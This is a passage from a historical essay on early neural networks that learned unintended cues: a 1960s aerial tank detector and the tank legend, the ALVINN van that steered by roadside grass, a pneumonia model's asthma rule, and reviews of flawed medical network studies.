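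The contractor, whose name the censors again removed, tried to solve the problem with a scanner that swept a narrow slit across the picture and recorded how much light came through, which produced a wave. If an object moved sideways, the same wave arrived earlier or later, and if it moved along the slit, the wave did not change. Slits at many angles dealt with rotation similarly, because turning the object mainly changed the order of the waves. One version of the equipment then counted how often the waves matched each of ten reference curves, another measured their frequencies, and both discarded the timing.

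The counts or frequencies went to a trainable classifier much like a perceptron. The contractor meant to use a machine called Conflex, but its disc memory failed, so the contractor simulated the machine on two small computers. In the frequency version, the simulation could handle only two classes at a time. The contractor adjusted the classifier's weights until it made no errors on the training pictures.

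Some tests used new pictures, but most reused the training pictures, rotated or shifted, because this was easier and the tests were meant to show that rotation and position no longer affected recognition.

| Test | Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, crossroads and bridges (new pictures) | Reference curves | 96.8%, 67.9% and 60.0% |
| Tanks against background (new pictures) | Reference curves | 88.9% and 61.4% |
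| All targets against background (old and new pictures) | Frequencies | 76.9% and 63.2% |
| Runways against orchards | Frequencies | 16.7% and 96.7% |
| Clearings against woods | Frequencies | 63.2% and 58.0% |
| Octagons against circles | Frequencies | 100% and 100% |
| Symmetrical against lopsided spoked figures | Frequencies | 52.1% overall |

The contractor reported an overall score of 84.3% on the tank test, weighted by the number of pictures in each class. The machine scored 88.9% on pictures of tanks and 61.4% on the others. If *t* is the fraction of pictures that showed tanks, then 88.9*t* + 61.4(1 − *t*) = 84.3, so *t* is about 0.83. A machine that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%, almost as high. In the test of runways against orchards, the machine answered "orchard" almost regardless of the picture.

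On frequencies, the 879 tests of targets against background included 471 targets, and the machine found 362 of them. It also raised 150 false alarms on the other 408 pictures. Overall, it was correct 70.5% of the time, while always answering "target" would have been correct 53.6% of the time. These totals mix old pictures with new ones, so they cannot show how much accuracy the machine lost on new pictures.

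### What the diagnostic tests found

To check the effect of rotation, the contractor trained the first version of the machine on tanks and tested it on others in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. The machine recognized 45 of 50 in the standard orientation, 45 of 52 in each of the next two, and 43 of 52 in the last. A chi-square test, which checks whether such differences are larger than chance would produce, gave no reason to think rotation mattered. But the recognition rate fell from 90% to 83%, and a test with about fifty pictures per orientation could easily miss a real drop of that size. The contractor warned elsewhere in the report that passing such a test does not prove there is no difference.

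There is also some doubt about whether the tanks were military vehicles or storage tanks. The contractor listed "Tanks" separately from "Tactical vehicles (e.g., trucks, etc.)" and never explained the word. It said that most of its pictures showed "cultural rather than military targets", which would include oil depots. The paper attached to the CIA memo includes "tanks" in a general list of simple objects and "storage tanks" in the more specific list that follows. Harley, Kanal and Randall remarked that oil tanks were a favourite object for recognition experiments because of their symmetry.

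On the other hand, the contractor tested the tanks against a "fixed standard orientation", which it normally set by laying a target's long axis horizontally. A round storage tank has no long axis, though a row of them does, and some of the pictures showed groups. Storage tanks seem slightly more likely, but the report does not settle it. If they were storage tanks, the rotation test shows very little, since a circle looks the same at every angle. A similar test with buildings is better evidence. The frequency version got 94 of 135 pictures right over nine angles, and its accuracy again varied between angles no more than chance could explain, though there were only about 15 pictures per angle.

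Another set of tests used simple shapes cut out of an opaque background. The contractor gave all the shapes the same area so that each let through the same amount of light. At least one group in 1966 therefore controlled for total light, the cue that the perceptron relied on in Minsky's version of the tank story. The contractor did this only for the artificial shapes, and wrote that grading the quality of the aerial photographs was far beyond the scope of the programme.

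The shapes also produced a clear case of poor generalization. The machine was trained to separate symmetrical figures, with spokes like a wheel's, from figures with one spoke slightly out of place. It learned the three training samples of each figure, but when the contractor turned and shifted the same figures, accuracy fell to 52.1%, barely better than guessing. The contractor blamed the scanner, whose slits varied in width by about as much as the thinnest spokes. The machine had probably fitted noise from the particular slits that scanned each training figure, which would make this ordinary overfitting. The contractor suspected "over-training" in the main experiments too, because it had continued each run until no training errors remained, even on very poor examples.

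A further diagnostic test came closer to examining what the machine had learned. For each of the ten reference curves, the contractor compared the counts from tanks with those from background to see which curves separated the two classes. Two or three curves accounted for most of the separation. The test did not connect these curves to anything visible in the photographs, so it could not have shown whether the machine was responding to the tank or to its surroundings.

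In *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, the contractor complained that each company seemed to pick test photographs that suited the peculiarities of its own device, "since good results promote any program". It wanted the government to build a shared library of film, with many examples of each target in different seasons and surroundings, and at different scales and film qualities. Such a library would have made it fairly easy to detect a machine that had learned to recognize the weather instead of the targets.

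### Was Fredkin's question about Philco?

In Branwen's reconstruction, the legend starts when Kanal and Randall present the Philco detector at a meeting in the early 1960s. Fredkin asks whether it has only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, and nobody can answer on the spot. People in the audience repeat the question as an anecdote, and over time people come to describe the possible flaw as a real one. Philco cannot correct the story because the Army has classified the results. Others add the missing ending, and Dreyfus eventually publishes a finished version.

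A reference in the 1968 paper makes the first step more plausible than Branwen's own evidence does. It lists a talk by Kanal and Randall, "Target Detection in Aerial Photography", at the WESCON electronics convention on 26 August 1964, 48 and a half years before Fredkin wrote of a meeting "about half a century ago". WESCON alternated between the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, and the reference does not include the city. A programme for the 1964 convention would show whether the talk took place where Fredkin remembered.

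Other details of Fredkin's account fit the Philco work less well. His phrase "random net" suits Rosenblatt's perceptrons, in which many connections were random, but it poorly describes the Philco network, which had regular blocks and calculated weights. He may have used the phrase loosely after fifty years. He also spoke of two pictures of a field, whereas Philco's method needed a collection of aerial pictures of tanks.

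Even if the network only ever received edges, Fredkin could have seen the original photographs on a screen and asked a sensible question about them. The removal of brightness therefore doesn't count against the reconstruction, though it does affect whether his suspicion was right. Branwen wonders whether Fredkin's question prompted Philco to use black-and-white edge pictures, but the group was already considering the Laplacian in 1962, so it probably had its own reasons.

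If Fredkin was talking about Philco, then, the network was almost certainly not measuring total light. But it could still have distinguished sunny days from cloudy ones, because the Laplacian preserves edges and sunshine adds them by giving trees and vehicles sharp shadows, the cue in Dreyfus's version. Branwen's better argument against this is that the published photographs seem to have been taken from low altitude in similar light. This is his impression of the pictures in one paper, however, and the classified reports may have used others.

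The story may instead have come from another military project, and several left the kind of reports that Branwen expected. Besides the perceptron and Conflex work, there was an Army project at the Stanford Research Institute, which Brain, Childress and colleagues described in *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*. They used photographic processing to reduce aerial pictures to solid outlines without grey tones, and planned to build a small recognition machine. Much nearer to Los Angeles, a group at Newport Beach was developing a recognizer in 1963 that made its decisions with lenses and photographic film and was intended partly for finding military targets. None of these projects is known to have shown a network trained on army tanks at a Los Angeles meeting, but the files are incomplete and censors removed many of the names.

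Philco is still the best guess because it is the only one of these projects known to have both trained a network on army tanks and presented target detection at a public meeting at about the right time. The guess is based on one man's memory of the question and another man's memory of the project, and neither mentions the other. If the Army kept Philco's final reports, they could show which flights supplied the training and test pictures, and so whether anyone tested the detector on tanks photographed on a different day.

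## Networks whose builders found them using unintended cues

Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992) that a network he had trained to steer a van was relying on the size of a patch of grass beside the road. His evidence was the training images, the network's weights and a road test that went wrong at a bridge. That same year, Hubert Dreyfus published the tank story, which describes much the same kind of mistake, without giving a source.

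### A network that steered a van

Pomerleau's system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered the Navlab, a converted Chevy van that carried cameras, a laser rangefinder and several computers. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes the first version, which took in both camera and laser images. By the time of *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991), the main input was a single camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels.

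Each of the 960 pixels fed five hidden units, the units between input and output, and each hidden unit fed 30 output units. That makes 4,950 weights, not counting thresholds. (The networks in the thesis had four hidden units.) The middle output unit stood for driving straight ahead, and the units on either side stood for sharper and sharper turns. Pomerleau did not train the network to switch on one unit and leave the rest off. He asked for a hill of activity around the correct direction, with the target for unit *i* set to

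*x*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ²/10),

where *d*ᵢ is the unit's distance from the correct direction, counted in units. If the correct direction fell midway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, their outer neighbours 0.80, and the next ones 0.54. The van steered towards the centre of the hill. With this scheme, two slightly different views of the road call for only slightly different outputs, which makes the task easier to learn.

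Pomerleau trained the network by backpropagation, the standard procedure for layered networks, which works backwards from the error at the outputs to correct each weight. At first he used 1,200 artificial road images from a program with nearly 200 settings for features such as road width, shadows and obstacles. The trained network could drive the van along a 400-metre path through the woods on campus. But when the artificial roads were straighter than the real one, the network made mistakes at sharp bends. Pomerleau also decided that simulating a highway with several lanes would be too complicated.

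### Why a good driver was a poor teacher

He then trained the network on real roads. A person drove the van for a few minutes while the network trained on the live camera image, with the driver's steering as the correct answer. Because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, the training set had no pictures of the van drifting towards the edge and no examples of how to get back, and a network driving by itself would need both. If the drive ended on a long straight stretch, the network would also "forget" what it had learned about bends.

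Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but someone would have had to switch off the learning during each swerve away from the centre so that the network did not copy it, and swerving in traffic was dangerous. Instead he created the missing examples with software that made 14 altered copies of every camera image, each showing the road as it would look from a different position. The 1991 version shifted the view in seven steps of 25 centimetres to each side. The version in the thesis used random shifts of up to 60 centimetres, combined with rotations of up to six degrees.

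The program also calculated the correct steering direction for each copy. It worked out where the driver's current steering would take the van after two or three seconds, treated that point as the middle of the road, and calculated the arc that would reach it from the altered position. To stop recent images from dominating, it kept a store of 200 examples and replaced them so that left and right turns stayed balanced.

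Pomerleau tested these additions on a paved bike path. He trained three networks on a 150-metre stretch that ended in a long right turn, then let each one drive a different 100 metres.

| Training images | Average position on the test stretch | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | Drove off the right side | Not applicable |
| Camera images and altered copies | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
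| The same, with the balanced store | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

All three networks trained on the same number of images, so the difference came from the mix of images. The first network had learned to turn right because the road had just turned right. This was one short test with one network of each kind, but measurement error can't easily explain a van leaving the road.

### A cue that the builder put in himself

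Shifting an image to make an altered copy left a gap along one edge, where the camera had recorded nothing. At first the program filled each missing pixel from the nearest recorded point on the ground, which stretched the painted line at the roadside into a sideways smear. The length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. Real camera images have no smear, and the network drove poorly on its own.

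This was data leakage, like the pencilled T on the tank prints, but here the builder had introduced the cue himself while filling a gap in the data. Pomerleau changed the program to fill the gap along lines parallel to the van's heading, since road edges and lane markings usually run that way. He then trained one network with each method on the same images and tested both on 100 new ones. The new method reduced the average error by 37%, from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

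The comparison worked because the 100 test images were unaltered and so had no smear. But Pomerleau did not test the smear by itself, and the new method made the copies more realistic in general, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

### Grass, guardrails and a bridge

In the case closest to the tank story, Pomerleau trained a network to steer a van on less than two miles of a four-lane divided highway, with grass on the left the whole way. The grass appeared in the shrunken images as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The further left the van was, the bigger the triangle and the more the van needed to steer right. The triangle's size therefore predicted the correct steering very well, but only where there was grass.

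When a guardrail hid the grass, the dark triangle turned bright and the network steered far off course. Pomerleau measured this on 180 test images, 32 of which had a guardrail on the left. The average error on those 32 was more than double the average for the full set, which implies that it was at least two and a half times the average for the other 148.

He also drew the weights as pictures, with one square for each pixel. All four hidden units had large weights in the upper corners, and the network largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. The network drove for about four miles, helped by light traffic and a lack of guardrails. Then it reached a bridge with concrete barriers in place of the grass, where the van swerved sharply and the safety driver had to take over. Earlier in the drive it had made smaller swerves towards or away from other cars, depending on how bright they were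 against the background.

The grass really does take up more of the picture as a van drifts left, and a human driver might use it too. Like the link between waterbirds and water, this link exists in the world, but not everywhere. The weather cue in the tank story, by contrast, was an accident of careless photography.

For the same reason, Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would solve the problem. Suppose that using the grass cuts the average error from 2 units to 1.5 on ordinary road but raises it to 8 on bridges, and that bridges make up 2% of the images. The overall error is then 0.98 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 8 = 1.63, which is still lower than 2. A network that minimizes average error will keep using the grass and swerving at bridges, even though its training set includes them. Giving large errors more weight might have helped, but some of the largest disagreements between network and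 driver occurred when the driver had steered badly.

### Two kinds of noise

Researchers often added random noise to a network's inputs to make it less dependent on quirks of the training set. Pomerleau cited Sietsma and Dow, who had cut the error rate on a signal-classification task from 17% to 0.5% this way. He tried various amounts of noise, but every network trained with it steered worse than the one trained without it, especially past guardrails. The noise had obscured the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the networks relied more on the grass, an unintended cue.

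Noise shaped like things that might appear beside a road did work. Three out of four times that an image was presented, the program picked a spot, usually near one of the upper corners. If the spot lay in a patch about the size of a real object, the program changed the patch's brightness, for example by turning dark grass pale. Otherwise it added a new patch of uniform brightness. It grew new patches along the contours of a hidden unit's weights to give them a plausible shape. This also made each patch disturb the network as much as possible for its size.

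The network trained on these images had small weights in the upper corners and relied mainly on the line along the left side of its lane. Its error on the guardrail images was about the same as on the full test set. On the same highway, it crossed the bridge that had stopped the earlier network and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the width of the road disrupted its steering.

This is unusually good evidence that the network's reliance on grass caused the errors, because Pomerleau predicted from the weights which part of the image was responsible, made that part unreliable in training, and found that both the large weights and the guardrail errors went away. The driving distances are weaker evidence, because 21.2 miles was the best run and traffic varied from day to day. His fix depended on knowing where to expect distractions. He pointed out that a car directly ahead would hide the centre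 of the image, where his noise seldom fell.

Passing cars caused problems even without a misleading cue. Pomerleau (1992) noted in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that the network would encounter few or no passing cars during a typical four-minute training drive, and it could steer erratically when one appeared later.

Weather, the unintended cue in most versions of the tank story, caused less trouble than might be expected. A network trained on the campus path in sunshine, cloud or rain could also drive it in the other two. But a network trained without snow could not drive in snow, or vice versa, because the program that prepared the images measured how blue each point was. This made the pavement brighter than its surroundings on most days but darker when there was snow on the ground. Pomerleau trained a single network to drive with and without snow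 by using images of both, but he preferred to train separate networks for very different conditions and have the system choose between them.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The person at the wheel could see ALVINN's mistakes within minutes, but a network that advises doctors can be wrong for much longer before anyone notices. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, using 9,847 records for training and 4,352 for testing. About 11% of the patients had died.

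Each record listed 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The network used all 46 and took 17 of them twice, once as a number and once as a category, for a total of 63 inputs. It had eight hidden units and one output for the risk of death.

To compare the models, Cooper and colleagues counted the deaths among the patients each model rated safest. Every model that could pick out a group as small as the safest tenth, about 435 people, had at most two deaths in it. For groups of up to 60% of the patients, the eight models' error rates differed by no more than one percentage point. On this measure the network had no clear advantage over logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of the findings into a probability.

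The asthma story comes from a later paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), in which Rich Caruana, Lou and colleagues looked back at the project. Caruana had taken part in it. The paper compares the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, well above logistic regression's 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, logistic regression scored 0.843 and the network was only about 0.02 higher.

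One of the other methods produced rules that people could read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had worked on it in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) to find patients who could safely stay out of hospital. A typical rule predicted survival for anyone under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood. But on one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

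The rule accurately described the records. According to Caruana and colleagues, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than average. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the danger. Suppose 20 of every 100 of these asthma patients would die at home, and intensive care reduces this to 5. The death rate in the records would then be 5% for asthma patients and 11% overall, so a model that fits the records well would rate asthma patients as low-risk. If a hospital sent them home because of that rating, 20 of every 100 would die instead of 5.

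A held-out test can't detect this, because its patients received the same care. External validation would probably miss it too, because doctors at other hospitals also know that asthma is dangerous, and the records already came from 23 states. The link between asthma and survival stops holding only when somebody uses the model to decide on treatment.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that their approach assumed a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma rule shows that this assumption was false for patients with asthma. The ideal data would have come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital care, which would have been unethical. They proposed instead to give the finished model to some doctors and not others, and compare how their patients did.

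Intensive care may be only part of the explanation. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner. If so, part of their lower risk was present before they reached the hospital and would remain if the hospital changed its policy. Researchers cannot separate the two effects using these records, because they include only hospital patients.

### What the network had learned about asthma

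The researchers saw the asthma pattern in the rules and inferred that the neural network had learned it too, although people often tell this as a story about the network. Caruana and colleagues wrote that if the rule learner had picked it up, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Two years later, Caruana said the networks had "probably" learned it.

The network probably learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the published argument for this rests on other models. Asthma was among the network's inputs, and logistic regression learned the pattern. So did the model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the 14,199 patients in 2015, which adds up a separate curve for each finding and for some pairs of findings. Since such different methods found the pattern, it would be odd if a network of comparable accuracy had missed it. But a network can combine asthma with any of its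 other inputs, so it may have lowered the predicted risk for some asthma patients and raised it for others. The researchers could have checked by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a few hundred records and seeing how the network's output changed.

The researchers decided against the network because they worried that it might have learned other patterns like the asthma one that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who may also get more intensive treatment. The researchers knew several ways to deal with the asthma pattern itself, such as training without asthma patients or removing asthma from the inputs, though removing it might not have been enough, since the records also listed wheezing. They chose logistic regression, in which anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

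The worry was reasonable, because in the 2015 model chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the cause. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s. The abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says "we believe" the old network had learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease. This inference is doubly speculative, because the rule learner had not found those patterns.

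The decision in the 1990s was about trying a particular network on patients, and the same researchers still thought networks for pneumonia worth developing a decade later. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compared 11 models trained on 1,601 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had been treated at home, and tested on another 686. This time the outcome was death or a severe complication, and a network predicted it best. The group, which again included Caruana, estimated how using the network would affect costs and the quality of care, but called for further validation before relying on the estimates.

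### How the cues came to light

Both discoveries depended on circumstances that most builders did not have. Pomerleau's network failed in front of him, and it was small enough for him to draw all its weights. The pneumonia researchers happened to be testing a method with readable rules alongside their network, and they knew enough medicine to see that one of the rules was absurd. Even then, Cooper and colleagues did not mention the asthma rule in their 1997 paper, and Caruana and colleagues published their account 18 years later. Other builders may have found such cues and fixed them without writing about it, and many more probably never looked. The two cases show that trained networks picked up unintended cues, and in ALVINN's case why, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happened. Estimating that would require starting from a set of published studies chosen without knowing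 which had gone wrong, as reviewers of medical network studies did in the 1990s.

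## Audits of neural network studies in medicine

Dybowski (2000), in *Neural computation in medicine*, counted two articles on neural networks in Medline, a large index of medical journals, for 1990 and 473 for 1998. Reviewers criticized medical studies of neural networks for overfitting, over-optimistic error rates and unfair comparisons with older methods. The tank story involves a different mistake, because the network really does pass its first test. Finding such a mistake usually requires going back to the data, as several statisticians did with a blood test for ovarian cancer.

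### Why networks appealed to medical researchers

Diagnosis and prognosis are largely classification problems, and Dybowski thought medicine had two reasons to want help with them. Laboratories received more and more specimens, such as slides of cells, that only a limited number of experts could interpret. New instruments also produced so many measurements that even an expert could overlook something important. A network trained by backpropagation could fit complicated patterns without anyone specifying in advance how the measurements combined.

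In one of Dybowski's examples, a network sorted brain-wave recordings from nine patients into deep sleep, dreaming sleep and wakefulness with an error rate of 10.6%. Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new case the label of the most similar known case, had an error rate of 18.3%.

Some advocates made much broader claims. The 1999 review *Artificial Neural Networks in Laboratory Medicine and Medical Outcome Prediction* rated neural networks' results as "often better" than those of logistic regression, several other statistical methods and clinical judgement. In *Medical Analysis and Diagnosis by Neural Networks*, Brause wrote that successful applications showed human diagnosis to be "significantly worse" than diagnosis by neural systems.

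Some of the evidence was quite good. Ahmed (2005), in *Artificial neural networks for diagnosis and survival prediction in colon cancer*, describes a study that trained networks on 284 patients with colorectal cancer to predict who would die within a given time. The researchers then tested the 12-month network on patients from a second institution, as an external validation. The network was right 90% of the time, against 79% and 75% for two surgeons. The margins of error suggest that the test group had only about 100 patients. The 90% is also hard to judge without the death rate, because if one patient in ten died, predicting that everyone would live would also be right 90% of the time. Still, this was a more demanding test than holding out patients from the original hospital.

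A broader comparison, the European research project StatLog, was less favourable. It tried 24 methods, five of them neural networks, on 22 datasets, three of them medical. Dybowski quotes a critic, Wyatt, as pointing out that a network was the most accurate method on only one dataset, of DNA sequences. Traditional statistical methods won on 15, including all three medical ones. If all 24 methods had been equally good, networks would have won on four or five. But the project's report concluded that networks, used with care, had the best or nearly the best error rates in almost all cases. Both can be true if networks often finished close behind the winner.

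### Ninety-seven parameters for a hundred patients

Schwarzer, Vach and Schumacher, biostatisticians based mainly in Freiburg, searched the literature for uses of neural networks in cancer medicine and identified the most frequent mistakes, as they describe in *Artificial neural networks in oncology*. They published the results in 2000 as "On the misuses of artificial neural networks for prognostic and diagnostic classification in oncology". Two of them then reviewed prostate cancer studies in 2002. They concluded that there was "no evidence so far" that networks represented real progress in diagnosing cancer or predicting its course. This is a weaker claim than saying networks were worse, because a badly run study doesn't show that its method is bad.

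Ahmed was more enthusiastic about networks but repeated the group's list of mistakes in detail. Several of these mistakes come from using a network that is too flexible for the number of patients. The group had been comparing networks with logistic regression for some years because researchers were applying networks to problems where logistic regression would have been the standard choice, as Roßner, Schumacher and Vach (1996) noted in *Neural networks and logistic regression*. Logistic regression is equivalent to a network without hidden units, so the two are easy to compare by counting parameters.

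Suppose a researcher has records of 100 patients, 30 of whom died, and wants to predict death from ten findings. Logistic regression needs a weight for each finding and a constant, which makes 11 parameters. A network with eight hidden units needs ten weights and a threshold for each hidden unit, or 88 parameters, plus eight weights and a threshold for the output:

8 × (10 + 1) + (8 + 1) = 97.

According to Ahmed, overfitting generally occurs when there are fewer than two observations per parameter. By that rule, this network needs at least 194 patients. Ahmed also gives a stricter rule of thumb of at least three training cases per weight, which raises the minimum to 291 patients.

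Neither rule depends on the number of deaths. A study of 10,000 patients with 30 deaths would satisfy both but contain very little information about who dies. The rules can also be too strict, because builders can limit overfitting in a large network by stopping training early or penalizing large weights. A count like this is therefore a reason for suspicion, but only a test on new patients can show how much harm the extra parameters did.

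Suppose the ten findings have nothing to do with survival. The network has almost one parameter per patient, so with enough training it could probably fit nearly all 100 outcomes. On new patients, its predictions would be unrelated to what happened. If 30% of the new patients died, as in the original 100, and the network predicted death for 30% of them, it would be right 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time. Predicting survival for everyone would be right 70% of the time.

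Even when the findings do matter, a flexible network can distort their effect. Schwarzer and colleagues ran simulations in which networks fitted risk functions that were "far from plausible". An invented example with age as the only input shows how this can happen. In logistic regression, the predicted risk can only rise steadily with age or fall steadily. In a network, each hidden unit can act as a switch that turns on at a particular age. Two such units are enough to give this risk of death:

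risk = 1 / (1 + exp(2.2 − 4.4*s*(age − 62.5) + 4.4*s*(age − 63.5))),

where *s* is close to 0 for negative numbers and close to 1 for positive ones. At age 62 both units are off and the risk is 10%. At 63 one unit is on and the risk is 90%. At 64 both are on, they cancel out, and the risk is 10% again. No doctor would believe this, but training could produce it if the only 63-year-old in the data had died. With one input, a simple graph would reveal the spike. With ten, it could lie in some combination of findings that nobody thinks to plot.

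Readers can do this kind of arithmetic only if a paper reports the number of hidden units or weights, so Ahmed counts omitting that number as a mistake in its own right.

### Flattering error rates and weak opponents

The list also includes error rates that make a network look better than it is because the researchers had a very small test set or did not report results for held-out patients. The problem persisted in breast cancer studies, most of which did not evaluate their networks on an independent test set, according to *Artificial Neural Networks in Mammography Interpretation and Diagnostic Decision Making*.

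A held-out set can also give too low an error rate if researchers use it to choose between networks. If 20 networks each have a true error rate of 30%, a researcher might test them all on the same 50 patients and report the best. If the networks make their errors independently, the best will typically make about 9 errors, an error rate of 18%. Real networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. The brain-wave network in Dybowski's example was the best of a group with 4 to 20 hidden units, trained from five random starting points. Dybowski mentions no separate test of the chosen network, so its 10.6% may be somewhat too low.

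Medical researchers had methods for getting more out of small data sets, such as cross-validation, which divides the patients into groups and holds out each group in turn for testing. *The effect of data sampling on the performance evaluation* compared cross-validation with two other methods, using a network for blood clots in the lung (1,064 cases) and another for breast cancer (206 cases).

One of the colon cancer studies that Ahmed presents as a success shows how a small test can make a network look more accurate than it is. Researchers wanted to distinguish ordinary colon tumours from those related to inflammatory bowel disease, which require much more drastic surgery. They measured the activity of 8,064 gene fragments in 39 specimens and kept the 1,192 that differed significantly between the two kinds. They then trained a network on 27 specimens, and it classified the other 12 correctly.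 But nine of the 12 were ordinary tumours, so labelling every specimen ordinary would have scored 75%. A network with a true accuracy of 78% would get all 12 right about one time in 20. Ahmed's description also seems to imply that the researchers used all 39 specimens to choose the 1,192 fragments. If so, the test specimens' labels influenced the choice of inputs.

A network can also look good because it is compared with a weak method. Schwarzer and colleagues wanted researchers to compare networks with methods of similar flexibility. One option was logistic regression with added terms for the squares and products of findings. With ten findings, this model would have 66 parameters, not far short of the 97 in the example above, so it would need just as much protection against overfitting.

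Another study in Ahmed's review did not compare its network with a regression. Its researchers trained the network on 5,007 colorectal cancer patients and tested it on 3,005 others. The network's AUC was 0.815, against 0.737 for the standard staging system, which classifies a cancer by the size of the tumour and how far it has spread. With thousands of test patients, the difference is clearly not due to chance. However, the staging system sorts patients into a handful of groups and ignores differences within them. A regression on the same measurements as the network would not have this limitation and might have done as well.

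Defenders of networks sometimes relied on the same kind of comparison. Bostwick and Burke (2001), in *Prediction of individual patient outcome in cancer*, argued for networks over Kaplan–Meier curves, which plot the share of a group still alive over time. They reasonably objected that the curves can handle only one or two variables effectively, but this is equally an argument for regression. Against other statistical methods, they claimed only that networks were "as accurate as the best", could capture complex patterns without prior knowledge, and could be reduced to a simpler model when the patterns were simple. This is a much more modest case than Brause's. The claim about simpler models also depends on having enough data, since a network that has fitted noise will appear to have found a complex pattern.

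Even when researchers compared a network with a suitable alternative, they often concluded that one was better without checking whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. Suppose a network makes 20 errors on 100 patients and a regression makes 25. Only the patients on whom exactly one method was right help show which is better. If the network alone was right on 10 patients and the regression alone on 5, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time even if the two methods were equally accurate, as it would in 15 coin tosses.

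The remaining mistakes concern survival times. Studies usually end before every patient's outcome is known, and statisticians call the patients with unfinished records censored. Some researchers left these patients out. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients die within five years, 8 of them in the first year. A study has followed 50 patients for five years, and 10 have died. Another 50 joined a year ago, and 4 have died. If the researchers drop the 46 recent patients who are still alive, they are left with 14 deaths among 54 patients, a rate of 26% instead of 20%. Other researchers divided the follow-up into numbered intervals and used the interval's number as an input, so the predicted chance of surviving the third interval was the same whether it lasted a month or a year.

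### Networks won only in the smaller studies

In *Comparison of artificial neural networks with other statistical approaches* (2001), the statistician Daniel Sargent reviewed 28 published studies that had each compared neural networks with regression on more than 200 patients. Networks did better in 10 studies, regression did better in 4, and the two performed about equally in the other 14. The pattern changes when the studies are divided by size.

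| Patients in the study | Network better | Similar | Regression better |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 (8 studies) | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Up to 5,000 (20 studies) | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All 28 studies | 10 | 14 | 4 |

If study size had no bearing on the result, the chance of all ten network wins falling outside the eight largest studies would be only about 1.4%. If networks had a real advantage, they should have done best in the largest studies, because a flexible method needs a lot of data to find subtle patterns without overfitting. Sargent saw some sign of publication bias, which would help explain why they didn't. Researchers with a small study and no improvement to report may not publish it, but a study of 10,000 patients is likely to be published whatever the result. Over-optimistic error rates in small studies would have a similar effect. The Pittsburgh pneumonia project, a large study, also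 fits the pattern.

Ahmed reports one exception, a comparison on 37,500 colon cancer cases in which a network predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.876, against 0.82 for standard regression. When both models were set to identify 95% of the deaths, the network correctly identified 41% of the survivors and the regression 27%. The difference is substantial, though a regression that included squares and products of the input variables might have narrowed it.

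Defenders of networks could also argue that the data favoured regression from the start. Ahmed, citing Sargent, points out that researchers tend to collect the findings that earlier regressions identified as important. A finding that matters only in combination with another may therefore be missing from the database. Measurement error can also hide a complicated pattern. If risk jumps at a certain true blood pressure, but the readings are off by ten points either way, the jump appears in the data as a gentle slope that a regression can fit quite well. These arguments may explain why networks added so little, but they aren't reasons for a hospital to use one.

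Sargent concluded that networks should not replace standard methods as the first choice for medical data, but that researchers should continue to explore both. In *Logistic regression and artificial neural network classification models*, Dreiseitl and Ohno-Machado (2002) described the technical similarities between the two methods and checked how well a sample of medical papers met quality criteria for each. Ahmed cites their review, among other sources, for the view that evidence conflicted on which method predicted better. Dybowski describes Goodman and Harrell's rule of fitting both models and keeping the simpler one unless the network is significantly more accurate.

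### Faults that the reviews were unlikely to find

Testing on new patients and comparing the networks with stronger methods would have exposed most of these problems, but not a spurious correlation like the one between asthma and survival in the Pittsburgh pneumonia records. The reviews are therefore good evidence that many published results were unreliable, but little evidence about whether the networks relied on unintended cues. The reviewers worked mostly from published papers, which seldom include details such as the order in which a laboratory processed its samples.

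Dybowski responded to complaints about "black box" networks by asking why doctors should reject a network if extensive testing showed it to be accurate over a wide range of cases and someone continued to monitor its performance. This is a fair reply to worries about overfitting, but a weaker one to worries about unintended cues. He recognized that an interpretable model has an advantage here, since its explanation may contradict known facts and so expose an error.

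### A blood test for ovarian cancer

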